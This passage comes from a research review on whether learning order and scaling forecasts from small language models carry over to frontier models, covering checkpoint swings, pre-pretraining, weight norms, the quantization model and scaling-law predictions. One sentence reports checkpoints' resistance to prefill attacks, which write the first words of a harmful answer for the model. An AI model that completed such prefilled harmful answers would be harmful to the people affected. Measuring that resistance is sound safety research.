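The account also has to explain why data matters so much when the text is randomly shuffled. Any 20 billion tokens should contain nearly the same mixture as the next 20 billion, so small differences between them must be able to change the outcome. That is easier to understand if the two answers are nearly balanced. A prompt whose answers count up from 1 to 32 is ambiguous by design, and a good predictor of text should give some weight to both continuations. A model could therefore keep both abilities and switch between them without running short of parameters. Tracing the circuits at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens would test this. In the May 2026 blog post that first presented the work, Wen and colleagues described the modes as distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits, but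 the abstract of the September paper refers only to different computations.

K2-Horizon's two pairs of models with identical batches offer another way to check whether the data determines which circuits win. If it does, paired models should tend to switch at the same points in training, at least on tests that are difficult for both.

The competition account predicts that in much larger models, swings on any given test will become rarer and move to harder tasks. A comparison of compute supports this. A frontier run at the Grok 4 estimate would pass the total pretraining compute of OLMo 3 32B within about its first 0.5%, even if half of the estimate went to reinforcement learning. A frontier model might therefore become stable on all six tests very early and still be unstable on tasks at the edge of its ability. The account doesn't specify how quickly this shift happens as models grow, and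 two sizes per family are too few to estimate it.

Wen and colleagues also found that scores on different datasets rise and fall together more in larger models. The correlation is usually low, and close to zero between sentiment and topic tasks, so one checkpoint can do the real task on one dataset and follow the shallow pattern on another. They find the higher correlation encouraging because it suggests a more general tendency to do the real task. It could also mean that a poor checkpoint of a very large model is poor at many tasks at once.

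The choice of checkpoint affects later training too. Wen and colleagues took two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly, and trained both further on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8% for the later one. After general post-training, it also scored 53% against 21% on resistance to attacks that write the first words of a harmful answer for the model. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related effect in a much smaller model. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than with 2.3 trillion. This kind of decline therefore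 isn't unique to large models, although the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

Three of the six tests also weaken Billa's proposal that RankMe, the effective number of dimensions in a model's representations, gives an early sign of hard skills. Wen and colleagues correlated a version of RankMe, along with other measures, with success across checkpoints on 14 datasets from the flipped-label, repeated-answer and successive-answer tests. The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the layer. Average correlations at the best layer were 0.35 to 0.56, but a random measure also reached 0.4 at its best layer. Checkpoints that did well could have either high or low values at the same layer.

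### A benefit that outlived its explanation

Some results from small models also hold for larger models, but the original explanations for them do not. One such result concerns pre-pretraining, in which a model first trains briefly on artificial sequences, often of interleaved brackets where each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. Earlier studies, with models of at most 1 billion parameters and less than 2 billion tokens of ordinary text, found that pre-pretraining made later training more efficient. They suggested that the brackets teach nested structure, which helps the model learn grammar.

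*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea at 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The bracket warm-up lasted 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. The three smaller sizes then trained on each of four text mixtures in separate runs of 21 billion tokens. On average over ten benchmarks, the bracket warm-up added 0.8 points at 500M, 1.4 at 1B and 1.3 at 3B. The same number of warm-up steps on ordinary text made little difference. In a longer run on one mixture, the 3B model with the bracket warm-up scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than the model without it did after 84 billion.

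The 7B model gained about 0.6 points on average, against 1.3 for the 3B model on the same mixture. Size may explain the smaller gain, but the 7B run also used a lower learning rate and fewer tokens per parameter (11 against 33), and its largest gain came at the end. None of these differences stands out as the cause.

The grammatical explanation did worse. The warm-up raised accuracy on BLiMP in nine of the twelve combinations, but in only one was the gain larger than that combination's variation between checkpoints. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the 500M model trained on C4, a collection of web text on which earlier work had reported gains at small sizes. Because the explanation failed even at a size where researchers had thought it worked, the recipe or the measurement is a likelier cause of the failure than model size. The earlier studies used much less text and batches of about 32 sequences,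 compared with 512 here.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the warm-up instead improves long-range retrieval, the ability to find something specific earlier in the text. They tested this by showing a model a list of nouns and then showing it the list again. The warm-up lowered the loss in all twelve combinations, and in seven the improvement exceeded the variation between checkpoints. Two other artificial tasks that require finding a particular earlier position, one of which has no grammar, also raised benchmark scores. A task that only requires removing duplicates lowered them by 7.2 points.

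Their repeat runs leave some doubt about this explanation. When they trained the 3B model on one mixture with three random seeds, the run with the second seed improved on nine of the ten benchmarks but became slightly worse at retrieval. On the mixture used for OLMo 3, the 3B model improved at retrieval but gained nothing on the benchmarks. Retrieval may explain part of the benefit, but the evidence that a small-model effect persists at larger scale is stronger than the evidence for why it persists.

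### Weight norms that shrink

A difference in training recipe can look like an effect of model size. One example is the weight norm, which measures the overall magnitude of a model's parameters. A 2021 study led by William Merrill found that the weights of T5, a family of Google language models, could keep growing during pretraining even as the loss levelled off. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, repeated the measurement on a 7B OLMo model and found that the norm fell consistently. He lists weight decay strength, learning-rate schedule, optimiser and model size as possible reasons, but does not test which of them explain the difference.

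Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Its effect on the norm follows from a simple approximation. If the optimiser's update is at right angles to the current weights, then after one step

R² becomes (1 − 2ηλ)R² + η²U²

where R is the norm of the weights, η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and U is the size of the optimiser's update before the learning rate scales it. Without weight decay, λ is zero and the norm grows at every step. With it, the norm moves towards the value at which shrinkage and growth balance:

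R² = ηU² / 2λ

This balance point falls with the learning rate, so the norm falls as the schedule reduces the rate. A common type of optimiser moves each weight by roughly the same amount, so U grows with the square root of the number of weights. Merrill divides the norm by that square root, so in this approximation his measurement does not depend on model size.

Experiments at about 1 billion parameters agree. In a 1.2B run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the weight norms rose with the learning rate at the start of training and fell as it decayed. Without weight decay, the norms grew. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that removing weight decay consistently raised the norms of 1B models. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the norms of the weights that produce queries and keys stopped growing at around 120 to 180 billion tokens,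 when weight decay began to dominate. Models of about the same size can show either the T5 pattern or the OLMo pattern, so the training recipe is the most likely cause of the difference. None of these experiments varied size while keeping the recipe fixed, so they can't rule out a smaller effect of size.

A falling norm is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) explains that where a network normalises its activations, rescaling the weights leaves the output nearly unchanged, so weight decay can shrink them with little effect. The overall norm can also hide changes in the opposite direction. In the OLMo model, the largest weights moved further from the typical weight as the norm fell. Stages of learning defined by the norm would partly reflect the learning-rate schedule.

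Models of nearly the same size can differ in other ways too. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tracks a depth measure, based on a model's internal representations of benchmark questions, through the training of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. The average fell in one model and rose in the other, with reversals in both. This could be because the OLMo checkpoints include later training stages that the Apertus ones do not, or because the data differ, but size is almost certainly not the cause.

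### What sparse checkpoints miss

These cases make it riskier to infer a learning order from a few checkpoints of one small model. OLMo 3 32B failed the successive-answers test for at most 40 billion tokens of training. Apertus 8B has a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), so the chance that one would fall within a failure of that length is at most about one in five. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the chance is at most about one in six. OLMo 3 7B has checkpoints roughly every 4 billion tokens, close enough to catch such a failure, but researchers seldom test them all. *Tracing Persona Vectors* uses 17, with none between 1.2 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used more, but none between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000, a stretch of more than 2 trillion tokens.

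Missing a failure may do little harm if the skill otherwise stays learned. Repeated swings are worse because they make the onset partly random. If a model passes a test at a random half of its checkpoints, the first pass comes at the second checkpoint on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 checkpoints. With Apertus 8B's spacing, that standard deviation is about 300 billion tokens, the length of Pythia's entire run. Two skills that both swing this way would appear in an arbitrary order. Requiring a model to pass three checkpoints in a row would reduce false onsets, but could also push the onset of an unstable skill to the end of training or beyond.

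Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how misleading one checkpoint can be by estimating the effect of the bracket warm-up both from the final checkpoint and from the average of six checkpoints in the second half of training. The effect on the benchmark average never changed sign, but the effect on BLiMP did in six of twelve combinations. In one 500M model, the warm-up raised the grammar score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but lowered it by 0.3 on average across the six. In the longer 3B run on C4, the warm-up appeared to add 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens and subtract 15.5 after 100 billion.

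Most of that variation came from BLiMP's semantic challenges, which cover quantifiers and words such as "any" that only fit certain contexts. The standard deviation of the estimated effect across checkpoints was 5.7 points on these, compared with 1.5 on word forms and 0.9 on syntax. These figures are for the difference between two runs, so they overstate how much a single model's score moves. Still, a learning order based on a few checkpoints is probably more reliable if it covers word forms or syntax than if it includes the semantic challenges.

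The stable results of Wen and colleagues on ordinary datasets also make the problem less serious. Most of the 91 tasks whose order agrees across model sizes are closer to those datasets than to prompts with a deliberate trap, so their order may be fairly safe from sudden swings. The order is most doubtful for tasks on which a shallow pattern gives a plausible wrong answer, where a small model's record can look orderly simply because the model never stops relying on the pattern.

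## Is there a theoretical reason to expect the same order at frontier scale?

The largest model in any direct comparison of learning across sizes is OPT-175B, and most comparisons stop at far smaller models. To expect the same learning order in larger models, researchers need a reason to think that size doesn't affect it. Theorists have proposed several, without agreeing on which matters most. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists accounts based on how often a skill is needed in the data, on imbalance between tasks, and on skills that depend on other skills. Studies of training add two more arguments, that networks tend to fit simple functions first and that networks of different widths train alike if engineers scale their settings correctly.

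### Frequency in the training data

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct argument for a fixed order. It assumes that a language model learns in discrete units, called quanta. Each quantum is a fact, an algorithm or a skill that a model either has or lacks. A well-trained network learns quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss, and a larger network or a longer run gets further along the same sequence. If this is right, a small model's learning order is the first part of a frontier model's.

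The model also explains why the loss falls smoothly when skills appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues assume that the share of predictions that use the k-th quantum follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

When a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and this loss follows a power law in size. Each new quantum causes a small, sudden drop in loss, but there are so many quanta that the average looks smooth.

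The timing of each skill follows from its frequency. If a model needs to see a quantum in use τ times before it learns it, then

onset in tokens = τ / p

Suppose that τ is a million, and that the training text requires one skill 4 times per million tokens and another 3 times. The first skill appears after 250 billion tokens and the second after 333 billion. If the developer changes the mixture so that the second skill's share doubles to 6 per million, it appears after 167 billion tokens, ahead of the first, with no change in model size. Any increase of more than a third in the second skill's share would reverse the order.

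The frequency argument therefore gives a reason to expect the same order in models of different sizes trained on the same text, and a different order when the text changes. The large share of worked solutions in K2-Horizon's corpus, for example, makes shifts much larger than a third seem likely for some skills. A quantum's place in the sequence also depends on how much it reduces the loss each time it is used. A skill that comes up 3 times per million tokens and saves 2 nats each time reduces the loss more than one that comes up 4 times and saves 1 nat. The basic version of the model assumes that every quantum saves the same amount.

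Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask is to compute the parity of three chosen bits (whether the number of ones is odd). Among networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons, larger ones learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The evidence is weaker for network size than for amount of data, because the results were noisier when the researchers varied size. This may be because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

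The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model, assuming that tokens in the same group rely on the same quantum. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, which roughly matches the predicted −1.08 given an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. But this result concerns frequencies in one very small network and can't show whether a large network learns the same quanta. The researchers acknowledge that scaling might change what networks learn altogether instead of adding to it. They also found that predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of their theory predicts a single jump.

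Researchers could test this by counting how often a corpus calls for each skill and using the counts to predict when models will learn it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that this is difficult because researchers have to discover the quanta after training, and the groups they find often don't correspond to skills that people would recognise.

Whether onset is proportional to 1/p also depends on the optimiser. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, simulated two independent skills competing for the same weights. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly in proportion to 1/p. With SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign to choose the direction, the rarer skill took no more than about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. This is because the common skill's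 gradient sets the direction for nearly every weight until the network has learned that skill, and then the rare skill's gradient does. Adam, whose variants are standard for language models, fell in between.

The common skill still came first in these simulations, so the optimiser changed the spacing more than the order. The order became less regular when Liu and colleagues made 40 skills share ten dimensions. Lion, a newer optimiser, learned some rare skills fully while failing on some common ones, with little apparent pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that today's language models are similarly crowded. If so, a larger model has more room for skills, and size itself could affect which ones it learns.

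### Skills that depend on other skills

A skill that uses the output of another skill can't be learned before it. This argument doesn't depend on the data mixture, so it is more robust than the argument from frequency. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues made a common skill depend on a less common one, which depended on the rarest, and the network learned the rarest first.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed how strongly one skill can depend on others in trained networks. Their composite task was the parity of 16 bits, and its four subtasks were parities of four bits each. When the training data included the subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion samples, compared with none of 40 when the data contained only the composite. They describe the task as fairly contrived and don't claim that real skills depend on one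 another as strongly. As a control on a similar problem, Liu and colleagues replaced the composite with an equally long parity of unrelated bits. The network learned this much later, so it had learned the original composite early by building on its parts.

Dependence fixes the order within a chain of skills but not between chains. Suppose ten skills form two chains of five, with each skill needing the one before it. Of the 3.6 million possible orders, 252 respect both chains. One model could learn all of the first chain before starting the second, and another could do the reverse. Both orders satisfy every dependence, yet the rank correlation between them would be −0.52. If arithmetic and translation rely on mostly separate skills, for example, dependence gives no reason to expect a small model and a frontier model to learn them in the same order.

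The dependences people see in a task may also differ from those in the network. Among the 91 tasks discussed earlier, some composite tasks appeared before their parts. There may also be more than one route to a skill. Liu and colleagues simulated a case in which either of two earlier skills was enough to unlock a later one, and the network no longer finished learning the final skill in the structure last. A larger model could plausibly have more such routes. Even in the parity experiment, design affected how easily networks built on the parts. With two hidden layers, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite, compared with 19 with one, and the deeper networks learned it much faster.

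### Simple functions first

Neural networks often fit simple functions before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If simplicity is a property of the function and not of the network, this bias could produce the same learning order at every size. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) makes this idea precise. It defines a simple function as one that a network can express with few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides over the input) or an attention head. It describes training that moves from one saddle point to the next, where a saddle point is a place where the loss is flat but some directions still lead down. Each time the network escapes a saddle point, it effectively uses one or a few more units.

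The clearest case is a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights, of typical size ε. Patterns in the data link inputs to outputs with different strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The weights for pattern k grow like e^(sₖt), where t is training time. When the weights for the strongest pattern have grown to about 1, those for the next have reached only about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

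If the first pattern is twice as strong as the second and ε is 0.001, this is about 0.03. The network has learned the first pattern and almost nothing of the second, and the loss plateaus until the network learns the second too. The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula, so the data alone determine the order.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that any resting point of training in a narrow network, including its best solution, has an exact counterpart in every wider network of the same design. The counterpart is usually a saddle, so training can pass through it and continue to a better solution. This is the closest theoretical result to showing that a large model can follow a small one's path before going further.

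The conditions are hard to meet, however. If ε were 0.5 in the same example, the second pattern's weights would already be about 0.7 when the first pattern's reached 1, so the network would learn the two almost together. Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, from different starting weights. Their analysis of how training moves between saddles covers two-layer networks in the limit of very small updates. In their simplified attention model, the stages come from random differences between heads at the start of training rather than from the strengths of patterns in the data.

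The simplicity and frequency arguments also overlap. In another simplified attention model, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that each sudden drop in loss comes from one head learning the most prominent feature not yet learned. Prominence depends on the training data, so a developer could also change the order of these stages by changing the data mixture.

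The theory also can't be used to rank skills by simplicity, because nobody knows how many units a transformer needs to name a capital city or form a plural. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* similarly objects that measures of how complex a function is don't translate into measures of how hard a task is.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) defines simplicity by description length and treats learning as finding the shortest total description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it leaves. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits of corrections per example, while the full rule takes a million bits and leaves 0.5. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to about 10 million examples, and the full rule gives the shorter total after that. In the paper's experiments on a partly artificial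 benchmark, neural networks moved through features in the order this predicts.

This account predicts that models generally learn shortcuts first and real rules later, which fits the previous section's results on tests with tempting wrong answers. It doesn't explain why, on several of those tests, the larger model sometimes got past the shortcut when the smaller one, after similar amounts of similar text, did not. If the amount of data determines when a model switches from the shortcut to the rule, the theory needs an extra assumption to explain this difference, such as a stronger effective penalty on complex rules in small networks.

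### Scaling the training settings with width

Another reason to expect small and large networks to train alike is that engineers can choose settings that make them do so.

In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, each neuron adds up contributions from 1,000 others. If an update moves every weight by 0.001 and all these changes push the same way, the neuron's output shifts by about 1 for inputs of typical size 1. In a network ten times wider, the same update shifts the output by about 10, so training at the same learning rate changes the network much more abruptly. The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2020, corrects this by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to width. In this example it would divide the learning rate by ten. As the width grows under μP, training approaches a fixed limit, and networks close enough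 to that limit should learn the same things at the same time.

How closely networks of different widths match when trained with μP depends on the task. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas, Alexander Atanasov and colleagues found that these networks had the same loss curves early in training and even made the same predictions on individual test examples. On an easy image task, this lasted throughout training. On harder tasks, including language modelling, the networks diverged more as training went on. The narrow ones did worse, and averaging several of them didn't fix this. These results support expecting the same learning order across widths early in training, but give much less support for expecting it later. μP also covers only width. Scaling depth needs further rules, and μP doesn't address the larger number of training tokens used at the frontier.

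### When loss curves coincide

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can progress similarly across model sizes when engineers control these settings. The team trained Celerity, a family of models in five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves nearly coincided, which they call collapse. In earlier runs at 20 tokens per parameter, the curves matched from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, about a thousandfold range in compute. A departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault in the 1.8B run well before the loss began to rise.

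Collapse requires three things to match across sizes: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser's timescale, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates. The timescale is

τ = 1 / (ηλT)

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and T the number of steps. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in the quantization model.) Curves for Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, don't coincide. The open suites differ far more widely in tokens per parameter.

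Even where the conditions hold, a shared loss curve doesn't prove a shared order of skills, because the loss sums contributions from all skills. If two skills each lower it by 0.01 nats, two models can learn them in opposite orders and still have identical loss curves. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for more study of how training shapes models, developers can already predict the loss of a planned run with reasonable accuracy, but extending such predictions to capabilities remains a challenge.

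Dividing by the final loss also hides differences in absolute loss. If the normalised loss is 1.1 halfway through both runs, a small model that ends at a loss of 3 is at 3.3, and a large one that ends at 2 is at 2.2. If each skill appears at a fixed loss, the two models have quite different skills at that point.

Induction heads show the same problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest Celerity model trains on 6 billion tokens and the largest on 78 billion. Given their batch sizes, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the onset of induction heads at about 0.5 billion tokens in the smallest model and 1.1 billion in the largest. Both figures are extrapolations, since Celerity's context length is four times the longest they tested. The heads would then form about 8% of the way through the smallest model's training and 1.4% of the way through the largest's, although the normalised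 loss curves match. Any skill that appeared at a fixed fraction of training, say 4%, would come before induction heads in the small model and after them in the large one.

### The extrapolator's circle

None of these arguments establishes that the order is the same at frontier scale, so the case still relies on small models resembling large ones. Biologists face the same difficulty when they use animals to learn about people. In *Brute Science* (1996), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that experiments on rats support conclusions about humans only if the two species don't differ in ways that matter to the result. Researchers would have to study humans to find that out, which would make the rats unnecessary. Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), called this the extrapolator's circle. The same objection seems to apply to a learning order found in Pythia, because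 showing that a frontier run resembles Pythia in the relevant respects requires the frontier checkpoints that researchers lack.

Steel replies that the comparison needn't be complete. Researchers can work out the mechanism in the model organism step by step, then compare it with the target only at the steps where a difference is likely. If a difference at an early step would have to show up at a later one, checking the later step is enough. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but seldom in mice. Mice neutralise the toxic form of the chemical far more effectively than rats, so researchers need to find out how well people neutralise it, which they can do without a trial in which people eat the poison.

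The theories above suggest where a frontier run is most likely to depart from a small one, and what limited comparison would reveal it.

| Stage | Why the order could differ | A comparison short of a full checkpoint suite |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training text | Skill frequencies change | Estimate how often each corpus calls for a set of chosen skills |
| Batch size, context length and optimiser | Onsets shift by different amounts | Train small models with the frontier recipe |
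| Early training | Widths agree best here, so a difference is less likely | A few closely spaced checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens |
| Late training | Widths diverge, and large models reach skills that small ones don't | A few late checkpoints, tested on skills of similar difficulty |
| Changes of data stage and post-training | The curriculum determines when skills appear | One checkpoint on each side of every change |

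The best skills to compare are those that have similar frequency and don't depend on each other, because their order is the easiest to reverse. By Steel's argument about later steps, a few checkpoints could also replace some of the other checks. If different text or a different optimiser had reversed two skills, a checkpoint taken between their onsets would show the skill that small models learn second without the one they learn first.

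Extrapolating from small models to large ones is easier in one respect than extrapolating from rats to people, because developers can train models of every size in between on identical data, while nobody can breed a series of animals between a rat and a person. K2-Horizon's matched pairs of models are steps in such a series. If an order holds over several steps, it more plausibly holds over the next one, unless some new effect begins only at larger scale.

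In another respect, language model researchers are worse off than biologists. Steel's method requires knowing the mechanism in the model system well enough to say where differences are likely. Researchers know this much about induction heads and a few small circuits, but not about most of the 91 tasks, let alone the harder skills that only large models learn. Biologists can also study human tissue and the medical records of people exposed by accident, but for most of the comparisons in the table, researchers outside a frontier company would need training text, recipes or checkpoints that the company keeps private.

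## How well have small models predicted larger ones?

Developers can't tune a frontier run by trial and error, so they forecast its results from smaller runs. Some of these forecasts are public, along with the larger model's results. The most informative forecasts were fitted without data from the larger model.

### The final loss

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

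L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, c is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, and a and b are constants (b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows). OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results from the run. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss, although OpenAI showed the match only in a chart and gave no error figure.

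Marin, an open-model project that began at Stanford, trained its Delphi suite of models with one recipe, on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the card for one of the smaller models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss that was accurate to within 0.2%, based on runs that used 300 times less compute.

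The accuracy of such forecasts depends heavily on the formula used. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) tried several methods of predicting the final losses of the seven largest Delphi runs from the 81 smaller ones. The standard scaling law missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018. Li and Liu's method, which uses a general-purpose predictor for tables of numbers called TabPFN, missed by only 0.009, but they applied it in retrospect. Its error also grew the further it extrapolated, from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

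Marin has had some success with mixture-of-experts models too. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, finished within 1% of its registered loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It predicts the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text, from four models of 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters. The Chinese technology news site Huxiu reports in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) that these four took about 1% of the 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP planned for the large run.

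On 25 August, when this run was about 4% complete, Li and Liu froze a TabPFN forecast of its remaining loss curve and archived Marin's official law beside it. Marin's law takes the loss of the four small models at a given fraction of training and extrapolates it to the large model's compute. TabPFN also had the first five measurements from the large run. Over the next 14 evaluations, which reached about 15% of training, Marin's law was off by 0.058 nats on average and TabPFN by 0.022. Without the five early measurements, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than Marin's law, so its advantage came from those measurements and not from a better way of extrapolating the small models.

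The 535B run finished pretraining on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). During the run, the team changed the data mixture and lengthened the context from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Comparing the final loss with the forecast therefore does not isolate the effect of scale.

These forecasts may be less certain than their stated intervals suggest. In a simulation based on Pythia-like data, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% intervals covered the losses at larger, held-out scales only 61% of the time. Li and Liu's 90% interval contained all 14 later measurements of the Marin run, but 14 measurements from a single run are much weaker evidence than 14 separate forecasts would be.

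### The best split between parameters and text

The most expensive failure came from using the same kind of curve to decide how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow much faster than training tokens. By their exponents, a developer with a hundred times more compute should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, so each should be ten times larger. By then, developers had followed the earlier advice and trained several large models on too little text.

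Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that affect small models more than large ones. Lourie and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that these include whether to count the table of token vectors as parameters, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and how carefully to tune each size. Their own experiments suggest that tuning matters most. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings, they could not recover a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

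Hoffmann's correction has problems too. One of his methods fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with the same compute and takes the lowest point as the best size. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues found that this method is biased even on artificial data without noise. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, it gives too low a parameter count, an error they estimate would waste about $1.4 million of compute. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training set-up and the optimisation method, and any of these can change the conclusion.

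The best split is probably harder to forecast than the loss because the loss changes very little near its lowest point. A small error in the measured losses hardly affects the forecast loss but can shift the estimated best split a lot.

### Scores on particular skills

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using the HumanEval benchmark and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the forecasts before training ended. The formula was

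−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where the average is over the problems in a group, and α and k are positive constants. To see how this works, suppose that k is 0.1 and the left side is 1 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 37%. A thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left side and raise the typical pass rate to about 61%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It described its forecasts for GPT-4 as very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. But the method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a pass rate of almost zero. It can therefore forecast how a skill improves once small models show some sign of it, but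 not when a skill they lack will appear.

Li and Liu's results on ordinary benchmarks show that errors can grow quickly even with a small increase in model size. They used records from models of up to 530 million parameters to forecast average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks for models of 750 million and 1 billion. The mean error was 0.8 percentage points at 750 million and 2.5 at 1 billion, where almost all the forecasts were too low. Most of the 1B models scored higher than any model in the initial records, so the predictor had no examples of such high scores. Errors on single benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 5.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The error on MMLU is probably low partly because models of this size do poorly on it.

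Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on forecasts that use small models' pretraining loss to predict task scores at larger scale. Straight-line laws fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. Averaging over many tasks can hide these problems. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) found that, in models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, more compute improved performance overall but helped unevenly across areas of knowledge.

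These findings are compatible with Xia and colleagues' evidence that OPT models with the same loss perform alike, because that evidence covers only losses that models have already reached. Performance also depends on post-training. OpenAI recently published its models' pretraining perplexity, and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. On that reading, most of the progress between them came from post-training, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted it.

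### Abilities that appear late or reverse

A trend among small models can also reverse in larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether the person was right to take it. In the worked examples, good bets win and bad ones lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model that has picked up the pattern of the examples judges the bet by its outcome. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had reported similar reversals, which they called U-shaped scaling.

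Extrapolating from the smaller models would have got even the direction wrong. The task resembles the tests by Wen and colleagues that have a tempting wrong answer.

Researchers can try to predict when larger models will gain a skill that small models lack by training the small models on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started with models that did no better than chance when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Further training on the task let smaller models do it. They varied the amount of this extra training data and fitted a function to the results to predict when models would manage the task from prompts alone. On four benchmarks, including school mathematics and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

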